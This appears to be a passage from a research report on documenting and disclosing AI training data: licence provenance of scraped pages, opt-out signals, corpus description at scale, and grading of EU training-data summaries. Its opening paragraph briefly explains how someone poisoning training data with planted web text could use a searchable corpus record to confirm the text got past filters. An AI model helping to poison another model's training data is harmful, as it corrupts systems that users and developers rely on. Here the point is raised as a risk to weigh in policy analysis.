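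Someone who poisons training data by planting misleading text on a website could use the record to check whether the text got past a company's filters. Letting people search only for their own works wouldn't prevent this, because the planted text is the attacker's own work. An attacker can already plant a random number and test the model for it, as Zhang and colleagues describe, but a record would make the check quicker and more reliable.

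A public index is more useful for catching test questions in training data than for cheating, because a developer who wanted to train on the tests could more easily download them. Xu and colleagues searched three web corpora for questions from 24 common tests and found up to 40% of SQuAD, a reading test. Most of the questions they found appeared with the correct answers.

Open Future doubts the value of tracing individual works for a different reason. It suspects that all the large developers train on nearly everything that is publicly available, and it would rather see the proceeds shared fairly. If so, a search for a public web page would nearly always show that it was used. But filters discard a great deal of scraped material, and it would still be unclear whether developers had used books and other material that isn't freely available online.

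Confidential access for auditors would meet several of these objections. An independent auditor could search the corpus on the company's own computers and tell an author only whether her book is there. This would avoid the central archive that Bitkom fears would attract hackers. Marone and Van Durme mention an informal precedent, in which researchers studying what GPT-2 had memorised asked its developers to search the training data for them.

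The author would have to trust the auditor, and the auditor would have to know that the company had supplied the whole corpus. A positive result is easy to verify by looking at the text, but a negative one doesn't show that the text wasn't used if part of the data is missing. Random numbers planted in web pages could also help to reveal missing data. If testing indicated that a model had been trained on a number that the auditor couldn't find in the corpus, the company would need to explain the discrepancy.

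## Can origin and licence be established for scraped pages?

Finding a page in a training corpus doesn't show who wrote it or whether anyone allowed the developer to copy it. Jo and Gebru want collectors to find out where an item came from before accepting it, but neither the EU summary nor a searchable record identifies a page's owner.

A library can usually say more about an item's origin and licence, because staff recorded where it came from when they acquired it, and a cataloguer added the author and date. Harvard's barcodes led to a copyright status for most volumes, and meemoo could label its photographs because it had the contracts. Libraries can also record that they are unsure. Candela and colleagues list "No known copyright" among the statements an institution may use, for works that are probably free of copyright but nobody can confirm it.

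A crawler receives only the page's code and a few technical headers. It can record the address and the time from these, but seldom the rights. Site owners often hold no rights in what they publish, as Lawenda notes in *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026). A forum's posts belong to its members, and a news site prints agency reports under licence. One page may also contain an article, a photograph and readers' comments, each with a different owner. Copies circulate without the original's notices. Most pages carry no licence, but that doesn't make them free to use.

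### Four layers of permission

Four different things can bear on whether a developer may use a scraped page, and people often mistake one for another.

| Layer | Who sets it | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence on a compilation | Whoever assembled the dataset | The dataset as a whole | Rights in the texts |
| Rights in the page | Authors, photographers, publishers | Each work on the page | Whether the law allows copying without permission |
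| Site's terms | The site's operator | Visitors' conduct, sometimes including AI training | Whether the operator owns the text |
| Opt-out signal | The operator, or a company that supplies its software | Crawling or training, by some or all crawlers | Whether the rightsholder decided |

The licence on a compilation is the easiest to misunderstand. Several large web datasets, including FineWeb, are released under ODC-By, a licence that allows reuse in return for credit. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, point out that this licence doesn't extend to the individual documents, whose authors keep their copyright. A dataset can therefore have an open licence even when hardly any of its text does. Candela and colleagues expect an institution to consider the licence of every item before it licenses the dataset. The compiler of a web dataset can't do this because so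 few of the items come with a licence.

A site's terms and its opt-out signals overlap, and their legal effect depends on the country. The EU's exception for text and data mining doesn't apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use, for instance by machine-readable means. According to Lawenda, German law accepts only a machine-readable reservation for online works, while the Slovak provision doesn't specify a form. Courts disagree on whether an ordinary sentence in a site's terms is enough. A site's terms may also exclude mining by contract, because the EU directive doesn't protect the general mining exception from contracts that override it.

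Few sites use their terms pages to object to data mining or AI training. Lawenda searched these pages in random samples of 8,000 sites from each of five countries, and estimated that at most 0.09% of reachable sites do so. A crawler that ignores terms pages therefore misses few objections, though it might miss some from important sites.

The layers can also contradict each other. A blogger may choose a Creative Commons licence that permits any use with credit, while the company hosting the blog adds a line prohibiting AI training. A developer that records only one won't notice the conflict.

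### One article, copied once

Suppose a freelance journalist sells an article on flood defences to a regional newspaper. The newspaper's robots.txt file disallows CCBot, the crawler that Common Crawl uses. A retired engineer pastes the article into his blog without the journalist's name. The blog's template prints "CC BY 4.0" at the foot of every page, and its robots.txt file allows all crawlers.

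| Step | What is on record | What is missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Author, contract, refusal of CCBot | Nothing, though the contract is private |
| Blog | Address, text, CC BY notice | The author's name; the notice is false for this article |
| Crawl | Blog's address, time of copying, page code | Any link to the newspaper |
| Public dataset | Article's text, blog's address, date, ODC-By licence | The CC BY notice, which software removed with the footer |
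| Training corpus | Tokens, and the address if the developer kept it | Author, newspaper, every notice |
| Published summary | "Common Crawl" | The blog and the article |

The newspaper's refusal stops CCBot from copying its site, but it also keeps the only copy with a byline out of the crawl, so only the engineer's copy reaches the corpus. A careful developer who went back to the blog would find the CC BY notice and be misled by it, since the engineer could license only his own words.

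The test under EU law is whether the rightsholder reserved the text. The newspaper tried to do so on its own site, but the crawler checked only the blog's robots.txt file. Even the newspaper's attempt may not count as a reservation, because a Dutch court held in 2024 that a robots.txt file naming only certain AI crawlers was not enough.

Outsiders may not be able to tell from the published summary which crawl a company used. The research group AIAL found in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most companies state that they used Common Crawl without giving the version.

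### Missing and false labels

The best-known early check of licence labels examined whole datasets. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) describes an audit of 1,858 datasets in 44 collections. Legal and AI experts guided the audit, which traced the datasets' sources, licences and conditions. Developers use such datasets to adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training. The project's software turned the results into standard "provenance cards". Kandpal and colleagues cite the audit as evidence that much online data has incorrect, ambiguous or missing licence information. The method suits datasets that number in the thousands and have identifiable makers, but a web corpus has billions of pages, mostly by people who have never heard of the corpus.

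Later audits rely more on software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) describes one that follows licences from datasets to the models trained on them, and then to nearly 140,000 software projects. But most models can't be traced this way from their declared data, because only 7.1% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, declare a training dataset, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). Of the 3,338 datasets in that audit, 96.5% had no licence file and 35% had no README file. Datasets without a licence file aren't necessarily unlicensed, since their metadata may name a licence, but users often get the licence's name without its terms.

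Whoever uploads a dataset also chooses its licence label. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) tracks licence labels through the same kind of chain and relies on this self-reported information for datasets and models. Such an audit can show whether a licence's conditions are preserved from one step to the next, but it can't detect a label that was wrong from the start. It also covers only models that declare their data, and the makers of those models may be more or less careful than others.

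### How the Common Pile checked licences

Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile from public-domain text and text under licences that let anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. A main concern was false labels, including those created by "license laundering", in which someone republishes a copyrighted work under a licence the owner never gave. To avoid this, they accepted a source only if they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence information. This ruled out OpenAlex, a large index of research papers, and existing collections of YouTube transcripts and Hacker News comments. Common Corpus includes data from OpenAlex, so the two projects disagree on how far to trust a label.

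The checks differed by source:

- For YouTube, the team picked over 2,000 channels that publish original material under CC BY, and transcribed 1.1 million of their videos.
- It downloaded about 330,000 archived wikis with open licences, then dropped those that seemed to contain much laundered text, such as collections of song lyrics.
- For one directory of open-access books, it required a licence statement in the opening or closing pages of the book as well as in the catalogue.
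- If a software project had several licences, all of them had to be open.

To find openly licensed scraped pages, the team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a marker for one of three open Creative Commons licences. On some of these pages, the marker applied only to a photograph, so the team manually checked the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept only those where all the content had a Creative Commons licence.

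The team in effect switched from judging pages to judging publishers, much as an archivist appraises a whole set of papers. This works well for a site with one publisher and a clear policy, but it effectively excludes the web's many small or mixed sites, which would include the engineer's blog. With this method, a developer can establish the licence for some scraped pages but has to discard nearly all the others.

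The remaining text was enough to train two small models, on one and two trillion tokens. They performed about as well as the smallest Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, which Meta trained in 2023 on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computation. That is a modest standard by now, but meeting it counters the claim that openly licensed text is useless for training.

Kandpal and colleagues don't claim to have caught every false licence. They gathered the data in late 2024, and owners may have changed their licences since. A public-domain government report may also quote a book that is still in copyright. The researchers left out text generated by models trained on unlicensed data, because nobody has established whether its makers may license it as they like. Many commercial corpora include text from other models, so their developers face this question as well as the one about scraped pages.

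### Who sets the opt-out signal

Even if a developer can't find out who owns a page, it can check whether the site refuses AI crawlers. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), a Data Provenance Initiative study, examined such refusals across the domains in three training corpora. According to Lawenda's summary, 26.5% of the 2,000 domains with the most tokens had restrictive robots.txt rules, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. Blocking had increased sharply in mid-2023, as site owners learned what their pages were being used for. By the end of that year, 48% of the leading news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers, according to a Reuters Institute count.

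Lawenda wanted to know who had set these signals. In October 2026 he crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that Common Crawl had recorded between July and September, and reached 3.4 million sites. He compared their robots.txt files with the templates that web companies use. The share of sites that opted out ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic.

Many owners of the sites that opt out probably didn't make that choice themselves. Shoptet, a company that runs online shops for its customers, refuses AI training by default. Defaults like this produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Where owners have to switch on a refusal themselves, at most 2.1% of a company's sites have one. Archived files suggest that Shoptet introduced its refusal in a single update between mid-August and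 mid-September 2026. Lawenda didn't survey the shop owners, and some may welcome the refusal. Whether such a default counts as the rightsholder's decision is an open legal question.

A site's refusal may also be lost when a developer gets its pages from someone else's crawl. Outside the Czech Republic and Slovakia, sites mostly opt out by naming the crawlers they refuse. Among sites that do this, the share refusing Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, ranges from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. A site can therefore refuse OpenAI's crawler and still be in a Common Crawl snapshot that OpenAI is free to download. To respect the refusal, a developer would have to check the site's robots.txt file for the name of its own crawler, even though a different crawler copied the page.

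Statistics based on Common Crawl tend to leave out sites that refuse CCBot. Lawenda checked this with a random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak register, which lists every domain in the country's zone. Of the reachable sites that Common Crawl had missed, 2.75% refused CCBot, compared with 0.35% of those it had recorded. Lists based on Common Crawl therefore miss about a third of the Slovak opt-outs. The difference also suggests that CCBot mostly obeys refusals, although AIAL cites a 2025 report in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl ignored paywalls or blocks.

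### Recording preferences at the crawl

Much of this information exists when a crawler visits, so developers could keep it. This is the best reply to the claim that scraped text can't be documented, and technical standards are starting to support it. At present robots.txt covers crawling but not what happens to the content afterwards, as Google's Gary Illyes explained in a video reported in *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026). A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has spent nearly two years on ways to express preferences about how content is used.

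One of the group's drafts, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines kinds of use, including AI training and search. For each kind, a crawler ends up with a value of allowed, disallowed or unknown. The other draft, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), sets out how to send these preferences. A server can attach "train-ai=n" to a single page, or put it in robots.txt for the whole site or one folder. A crawler could then copy a page for a search engine and store the refusal of training along with it.

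Under the draft, the file in force when the crawler copies a page determines the preference for that page. A later change has no effect until the crawler fetches both the new file and the page again. A stored preference is therefore of little use unless the developer also stores the date it copied the page.

These rules would help with the article on flood defences. If the newspaper admitted the crawler but refused training, the crawl would contain both copies, one with a refusal attached. A developer that found the duplicates could apply the refusal to the engineer's copy too. The drafts don't require this, but it would fit their general rule that a refusal prevails when preferences conflict. Blocking the crawler would leave no preference in the data. But admitting it would mean handing over the text and trusting every developer to respect the refusal, which many publishers will be reluctant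 to do.

None of this identifies the owner. Keller and Thomson warn that a preference in robots.txt shows only that the server sent it. The engineer's blog could send "train-ai=y" with an article he doesn't own, and the crawler would record a permission he had no right to give. Plain text also has no standard place for a preference, so the preference is lost when someone copies the text. Illyes and Thomson mention registries that would tie preferences to content wherever it appears, but they don't specify one.

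The drafts also allow developers to ignore the preferences. An earlier version of the vocabulary (Keller and Thomson, 2025) gave the example of a heritage organisation that ignores a preference in order to provide better access to historical web collections. The August 2026 version no longer includes this example and leaves the consequences to law and contract.

At the end of October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced their support for a simpler proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, by Kelley, who works at Anthropic. It uses an ordinary robots.txt rule but addresses it to a purpose, such as AI training, instead of a named crawler, so site owners would no longer have to keep up with a growing list of crawlers. Cooper (2026) explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that many existing crawlers could read such a rule straight away. The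 proposal has no official status at the IETF, but Cooper thinks it could become the standard in practice because all four companies have promised to support it by 2027. OpenAI describes its support as voluntary in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* and says its existing crawler controls will continue to apply.

A signal's meaning can also change. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that on 1 March 2027 Microsoft will stop treating two older tags as a refusal of AI use. At Google, the new signal will also stop Gemini, the company's AI model, from using a page to answer questions. Anyone who later reads a stored signal will need to know how the relevant company interpreted it at the time.

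### What a developer can still find out

A new crawl can preserve far more than most existing corpora contain.

| Information | New crawl | Existing corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Address and date | Store them with the text | Available if the developer kept them; otherwise someone can search old snapshots for the text |
| Opt-out signals | Store robots.txt and the page's headers | Common Crawl has archived some files; for a company's own crawls, only its logs can help |
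| Licence notice | Store the notice and what it is attached to | Available where the original page code survives |
| Site's terms | Store a dated copy | Available only if somebody archived them |
| Other copies | List the addresses of duplicates | Lost if the developer deleted duplicates without a list |
| Owner of the text | Known for some publishers, otherwise a guess | The same, with fewer clues |

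Storing the first five would take little space compared with the pages, and a developer could do it without settling copyright questions. The developer should record a licence notice as somebody's claim, just as Harvard's dataset separates catalogue data from the team's own guesses. "Unknown" also has to be an acceptable entry, as it is in a library, or developers will be tempted to fill the field with whatever label they find.

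Checking the live web can give the wrong answer about an older corpus. A Shoptet shop that a crawler copied in July 2026 probably had no opt-out signal then, but its current file may well include one. Archived snapshots are safer, but they cover only the pages and files that Common Crawl collected, and they can't supply information that no crawler saw, such as the journalist's contract with the newspaper. Even with a complete log, a developer could trace the article on flood defences only to the engineer, who might remember where he found it.

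## Can a corpus of trillions of tokens be described?

The author of the article on flood defences may never be known, but software can classify it from its text as an English-language news report on local affairs, without any information from the page's owner. The main obstacle to this kind of description is the number of pages.

Metadata can be complete or incomplete at the level of the corpus, the source or the item. Complete metadata for a corpus gives its size, languages, dates, purpose, processing and known gaps. For each source, it covers where the material came from, how the developer selected it and how much of the corpus it makes up. For each item, it includes a separate record with fields such as author, date, language and subject.

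A corpus can be documented well at one level and badly at another. Harvard has a record for each of its books, but only 10% of the records include a genre. How informative source descriptions are also depends on what the developer counts as a source, since "Common Crawl" can be listed as a single source even though it contains billions of pages.

### How much people could read

*Olmo 3* reports a pool of 9.97 billion documents, after filtering, for the main stage of training. One person spending a minute on each, for 2,000 hours a year, would take about 83,000 years to describe them all. At $15 an hour, the wages would come to $2.5 billion. By comparison, the team estimates that the computing time to train its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model would cost $2.75 million.

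Websites are a more manageable unit, but a corpus can still contain millions of them. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) found that a 200-billion-token subset of Common Crawl contained 18,500 sites with more than a thousand pages each and 14.7 million with fewer.

| Task | Number | Working years for one person |
|---|---|---|
| Every Olmo 3 document, a minute each | 9.97 billion | 83,000 |
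| Every smaller website in the subset, an hour each | 14.7 million | 7,350 |
| Every larger website in the subset, an hour each | 18,500 | 9 |
| A random sample of documents, a minute each | 10,000 | 0.08 |

A large company could easily afford nine years of work, and a sample of 10,000 documents takes only a month. If half of the sampled documents were news, the share in the whole corpus would very probably lie between 49% and 51%. This holds whether the corpus has ten million documents or ten billion, because precision depends almost entirely on the size of the sample.

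Sampling works much less well for finding rare things. If none of the 10,000 documents was a medical record, statisticians could be 95% confident only that such records make up less than about 0.03% of the corpus. Olmo 3's corpus could still contain three million of them. Sampling each part of a corpus separately helps. The Olmo team divided its web pages into 480 subsets by topic and quality, and reading a hundred pages from each would take one person about five months.

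### Documentation after the fact

Around 2021, researchers began to document well-known corpora that others had already used to train models. One was BookCorpus, which researchers at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had compiled in about 2014 to help match books with films. It contained free books from Smashwords, a site for self-published e-books. Google used it to train its language model BERT, and OpenAI used it for early GPT models. Its creators had described it in one paragraph and six summary statistics, including the number of books (11,038).

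In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) worked through all the datasheet questions for BookCorpus. They obtained the files through a security flaw on the makers' website, which they reported. They found only 7,185 different books, some of which appeared five times. Ninety-eight files were empty, and 655 were shorter than the makers' minimum of 20,000 words. Romance made up 26% of the collection, compared with 16% of the books listed on Smashwords in 2021. A notice telling readers who hadn't bought the book to buy a copy appeared 788 times.

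Bandy and Vincent had to answer "unknown" to the questions of when the makers collected the books and whether they kept the raw text. They also couldn't confirm that Google had trained BERT on the same version, and some of the empty files may be books that were later deleted. They estimate that about 3,490 authors wrote the books, but their calculation mistakenly uses 7,815 books instead of 7,185, and the correct result is about 3,200. Readers can catch the error because the datasheet includes the calculation.

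EleutherAI, whose members worked on the Pile in their own time, assembled it in 2020 from 22 sources, with 211 million documents in all, and later documented it themselves. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) answers many of the questions separately for each source, which makes it easy to see which origins are clear and which are not. The patent texts came directly from the US patent office, but the makers don't know how the film subtitles were collected. They describe checking every text as impractical and admit that they have "no idea" how representative any source is. For two sources, the datasheet still has a placeholder where the date should be.

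Describing a corpus source by source works least well for web pages. A sample of Common Crawl makes up 26% of the Pile's documents, and the datasheet's entry on what they are is just "webpages".

C4 consists entirely of web pages, which researchers at Google filtered from a single Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019. They published the scripts but not the resulting text. Running the scripts cost thousands of dollars, so Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) released copies that anyone could download and described their contents in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. Google's patent search site contributed the most text. More than a tenth of its patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so many of these were probably machine translations. Dodge and colleagues also highlight text from US military sites, which accounts for only about 0.02% of the tokens.

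Their most important findings concern the text that C4 leaves out. They could compare versions of the corpus with and without the list of banned words because the scripts were public. The list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word. In a sample of the removed pages, only 31% fell into groups of mostly sexual material. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics.

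The word list had also removed an estimated 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% in White-aligned English. These estimates come from a model that classifies the language of a page, not its writer. Because the model was trained on tweets, it may be unreliable for formal web pages, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Dodge and colleagues recommend that documentation of a web corpus cover its metadata, included text and excluded text. Later developers read their work. *BloombergGPT* (2023), which describes a language model for finance, mentions C4's unusually large share of patents. The developers still took 19% of their training tokens from C4 because they considered its documents high quality.

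### Counting, searching and sorting

Software can now do much of this work routinely. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) describes tools for counting and searching the contents of a corpus. The counts cover document lengths, languages, websites, duplicates, and signs of toxic language or personal information. The search tool can find test questions that have leaked into the corpus. The team ran its analyses on one machine with 224 processors and used a separate cluster for searching.

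Counting websites doesn't show what their pages are about. Wettig and colleagues therefore sorted pages by topic, such as health or politics, and by format, such as tutorial or academic writing:

1. They studied existing web directories and drafted categories.
2. They had a large language model from Meta, Llama 3.1, sort sample pages, then checked its answers and revised the definitions. For example, they merged comment sections with discussion forums because the model had trouble choosing between them.
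3. They trained a small classifier on about a million labels from a cheaper version of Llama, then on 80,000 from the large one.
4. They ran the small classifier on 200 billion tokens of web text.

This produced 24 topics and 24 formats. Knowing a page's topic reveals little about its format, so the two labels together describe a page better than either does alone. Grouping pages by similarity, the usual automatic alternative, mostly sorted them by topic and missed format, and the groups had no names.

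The categories are crude by a librarian's standards. Mathematics falls under science and technology, and recipes count as tutorials. Classifiers also make mistakes, and one with a 10% error rate would mislabel nearly a billion documents in the Olmo 3 pool. The totals could still be about right if the errors cancelled out, but not if the classifier regularly mistook advertisements for product reviews.

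Sorting can also reveal side effects of filtering. One widely used filter keeps pages that a model rates as educational, which changes the corpus's mixture of topics and formats. Wettig and colleagues found that copying the new mixture, without selecting individual pages by rating, achieved up to 84% of the filter's benefit on tests. A developer that reports only that it kept "high-quality" pages may therefore omit most of what the filter did. Publishing the mixture before and after each filter would show the change.

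Such results are easier to compare if developers publish them in a standard format. In 2024, the industry consortium MLCommons introduced Croissant, a format for describing machine-learning datasets so that software can find and load them. It extends a vocabulary that search engines already use. A Croissant file can list a dataset's creator, licence, files and record fields, and an extension covers details such as collection methods and known biases.

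The Croissant format is most useful for describing the corpus and its files. A program can read in a Croissant file that every record has a text field and an address field, but not what the texts are about unless somebody has analysed them. Platforms such as Hugging Face generate many of these files automatically from what uploaders provide, so if an uploader writes little about a dataset, the file's description of it will also be sparse.

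### Olmo 3 as an open corpus

The Allen Institute, or Ai2, published nearly everything an outsider would need to check its description of Olmo 3. This includes the training text, the larger pool it came from, the filtering and deduplication software, the classifiers and the final mixture.

| Level | What outsiders can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Size, mixture, order of training stages, rules for filtering | How well it represents the web or the people who write on it |
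| Source | Origin, selection method, number of documents, often a cut-off date | What earlier compilers of reused datasets left out |
| Item | The text, and for web pages a topic and quality grade | Usually the author, date of writing and rights; whether the labels are right |

Outsiders can find out, for example, what the team meant by quality. It trained a classifier to favour pages that resemble certain collections, mostly exchanges with chatbots and simple explanations from Reddit. Readers of a summary that used only the word "quality" would not learn that an accurate, well-written parish newsletter could get a low grade.

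The team also explains how it handled personal information in academic PDFs. One model checked the first page for sensitive details, and another identified the type of document. The team then asked whether documents of that type are intended for the public. The filter kept conference papers that listed their authors' names and employers, for example, but removed bank statements. It removed 4.9% of the PDFs in total. Outsiders may disagree with the rule or look for documents it missed.

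Some of the published figures are inconsistent. According to a footnote, the document counts for the training mixture cover unique documents. But the mixture has 9.1 million research papers in the typesetting format LaTeX, while the pool it came from has only 3.95 million. The mixture's count must include repeats, so the pool's count is a better guide to the number of different documents. These papers had also passed through two earlier datasets before they reached Olmo, so the team inherited the choices of the people who compiled those datasets.

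The excluded text is harder to study. Anyone can download the same Common Crawl snapshots and run the institute's software on them, as Dodge and colleagues did for C4. But Olmo 3 used 104 snapshots, compared with one for C4, so repeating the work would be a much larger job. The PDFs came from the institute's own crawler, so outsiders could not repeat that selection with the software alone.

Other researchers have used this openness. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a benchmark for membership inference attacks. Testing these attacks requires knowing which texts a model was trained on, and the published data for the earlier Olmo 2 provide that information. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), a team at Georgia Tech traced an Olmo model's social reasoning to its training data and found that dialogue-heavy writing about relationships between people had an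 outsized influence.

Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes the institute's newest release, five small models published on 30 November 2026 with their training data, code and 1,707 copies of the models saved at intervals during training. Researchers can compare these copies to see when an ability appeared. The largest model has only 2.7 billion parameters but trained on 5.27 trillion tokens, so it is hard to argue that a corpus of trillions of tokens is too large to document or publish.

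A company that keeps its corpus closed could run the same counts and classifiers and publish the totals, though outsiders couldn't check them against the text.

### Automation and reflection

Gebru and colleagues object that automating datasheets would let creators avoid reflecting, and C4 supports their objection. C4's makers filtered whole web pages using a list of banned words originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting offensive words. Reading a few hundred of the removed pages would probably have shown them how much harmless text they were discarding.

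Software also made it possible to measure the damage across hundreds of millions of pages, but Dodge and colleagues first had to think to ask whose English the list removed. Wettig and colleagues made similar decisions when they chose their categories, as did the Olmo team when it decided which types of document were private. Automation replaces reflection if a developer has a language model invent the reasons for creating a dataset, or publishes statistics without asking what they mean.

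Automatic counts can even encourage reflection, because developers get them early enough to act on them. Bandy and Vincent documented BookCorpus long after several important models had been trained on it, but a developer that recounts its corpus after every new filter can still change the filter before training. Automatic counts also help with datasets that keep changing. The Olmo team revised its sources throughout development, and nobody would have rewritten a long datasheet by hand each time.

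So the objection is stronger for questions about purpose, acceptable use and harm than for questions about content. For a corpus of billions of documents, most content questions would go unanswered without automation.

Questions about who produced a text are hard for both people and software to answer. In *Data Statements*, McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) revised a form for language datasets that asks who the speakers or writers are, which variety of a language they use and why the dataset's creators chose the material. They had tried an earlier version at a workshop with 38 practitioners and 29 datasets, including tweets, biomedical texts and proverbs. Unlike someone recording interviews, a crawler can't ask people about themselves, and Dodge and colleagues consider guessing a web author's identity both infeasible and ethically questionable.

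### Text written by other models

Synthetic data poses a different problem, because it comes partly from the training corpus of the model that generated it. After the main stage of training, the Olmo team trained its model on another 100 billion tokens to improve mathematics, coding and reasoning. At least 48 billion of these were synthetic. The synthetic data included flashcards made from Reddit posts, reading questions made from Wikipedia, and step-by-step reasoning from QwQ, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba.

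Suppose a Reddit user recommends leaving bread dough in the fridge overnight. A model turns the post into a flashcard and adds that the fridge should be at four degrees. The developer can record everything it did to produce the flashcard:

- the post it started from;
- the name and version of the model;
- the instructions it gave the model;
- any checks or filters it applied to the result.

None of this shows where the temperature came from. The model may have learned it from a cookbook, a food-safety website or thousands of pages at once. Researchers can search the model's corpus for likely sources if it is open, but if it is closed, as QwQ's is, they can only name the model. That model may also have trained on text from an earlier model, which would add another step that nobody can trace.

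Models also influence text that they didn't write. The Olmo team used Google's Gemma 3 to help decide which PDFs to remove from Olmo 3's training data because of personal information. The topic labels originally came from Llama. Wettig and colleagues trained a smaller classifier to reproduce Llama's labels, and the Olmo team then trained a simpler one to do the same. Even the description of this open corpus therefore depends on models with closed training data. Researchers can check a sample of the labels by hand, but they can't fully explain why Llama assigned a text to one category rather than another.

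Developers know about the synthetic data they generate or knowingly obtain, but not about all the synthetic text in the web pages they scrape. C4 already contained machine-translated patents from 2019, and Dodge and colleagues expected the share of machine-generated text to grow. They could identify the likely translations because Google says it translates foreign patents and the records show which patent office each one came from. A blog post written by a chatbot may have no such clue. Developers should therefore report, as a minimum, the amount of synthetic data they knowingly included, and give any estimate for the scraped pages separately.

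## Do disclosure duties produce usable documents?

The Allen Institute voluntarily described Olmo 3's corpus. Most large companies would rather not describe theirs, but the EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 now require them to. Enough companies have responded for outsiders to judge the results.

The best evidence concerns the EU summaries. Dick Blankvoort and Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab worked with Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla, which funded the research, to develop a way to grade the summaries. The lab has been grading them since January 2026.

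### How the lab grades a summary

Blankvoort and colleagues split the Commission's template into separate pieces of information and wrote questions about each. For the company's name and contact details, for example, evaluators ask whether the name is given, whether it identifies a particular organisation, whether contact details are given, and whether these are more specific than a general address. The paper calls these questions metrics, and 46 of the 242 concern scraped data. Each metric belongs to one of six dimensions of quality, which produce two grades.

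| Grade | Dimension | What evaluators look for |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Clarity | Unambiguous, relevant answers |
| Transparency | Completeness | All the necessary information |
| Transparency | Consistency | The same terms and structure throughout |
| Transparency | Correctness | Accurate and reliable information |
| Usefulness | Accessibility | A document that is easy to find and navigate |
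| Usefulness | Comprehension | Answers that the intended readers can understand |

A sufficient answer earns 1 point, a partly sufficient answer 0.5 and an insufficient answer 0. The evaluator multiplies these points by a weight between 1 and 25. The format of a date has a weight of 1 and the company's name a weight of 5. The list of scraped domains is worth up to 100 points because four questions about it have the top weight: whether it exists, whether it is accurate, whether readers can access it and whether they can read it.

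Evaluators skip questions that don't apply to a model, so each score is a percentage of the points available to that model. Letter grades run from A+ (95% or more) to F (below 25%). Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Methodology*, describe documentation graded C, for scores in the fifties, as "not transparent and useful".

The method has some weaknesses, most of which its designers acknowledge. They set the weights by their own judgement and haven't yet tested the metrics with authors, privacy groups or anyone else who might need a summary. A high usefulness grade therefore means that two researchers think people could use the document. In the first round, one researcher scored each summary and the other checked the scores, which is less rigorous than having both score it independently.

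Correctness is the weakest of the six dimensions. Nobody at the lab can see the corpora, so evaluators assume a summary is accurate unless it contradicts itself. A company could invent a plausible list of domains and get full marks.

### The first five

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues looked first for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They did find four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft.

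| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The four smaller developers mostly lost points for fixable faults. SpeakLeash should have described its public datasets in the summary but referred readers to research papers instead. Hugging Face published its summary as an interactive web page that was hard to save.

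Microsoft's document had more serious problems. It left out the questions on user data, and its answer to a question about whether public data had been used was "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". But Microsoft had not called the document a public summary, and the researchers weren't sure that it was meant as one.

Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that month that they were still working to understand the requirements, and Mistral didn't reply. In March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argued in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that if small teams could publish a good summary, well-funded laboratories could too. That answers the objection about cost but not the companies' other worries, because a team that trains on public datasets risks little by naming them.

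### From five to eighty

By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026), a public tracker, listed 80 summaries, of which the lab had graded 64. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but didn't have one. In early August the figures had been 39 and 20.

The timing suggests that enforcement powers matter more than the duty itself. The six well-known developers published nothing in the first five months of the duty, but all had published at least one summary by the first week of August 2026, when the AI Office's powers began. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but by December ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek had published too.

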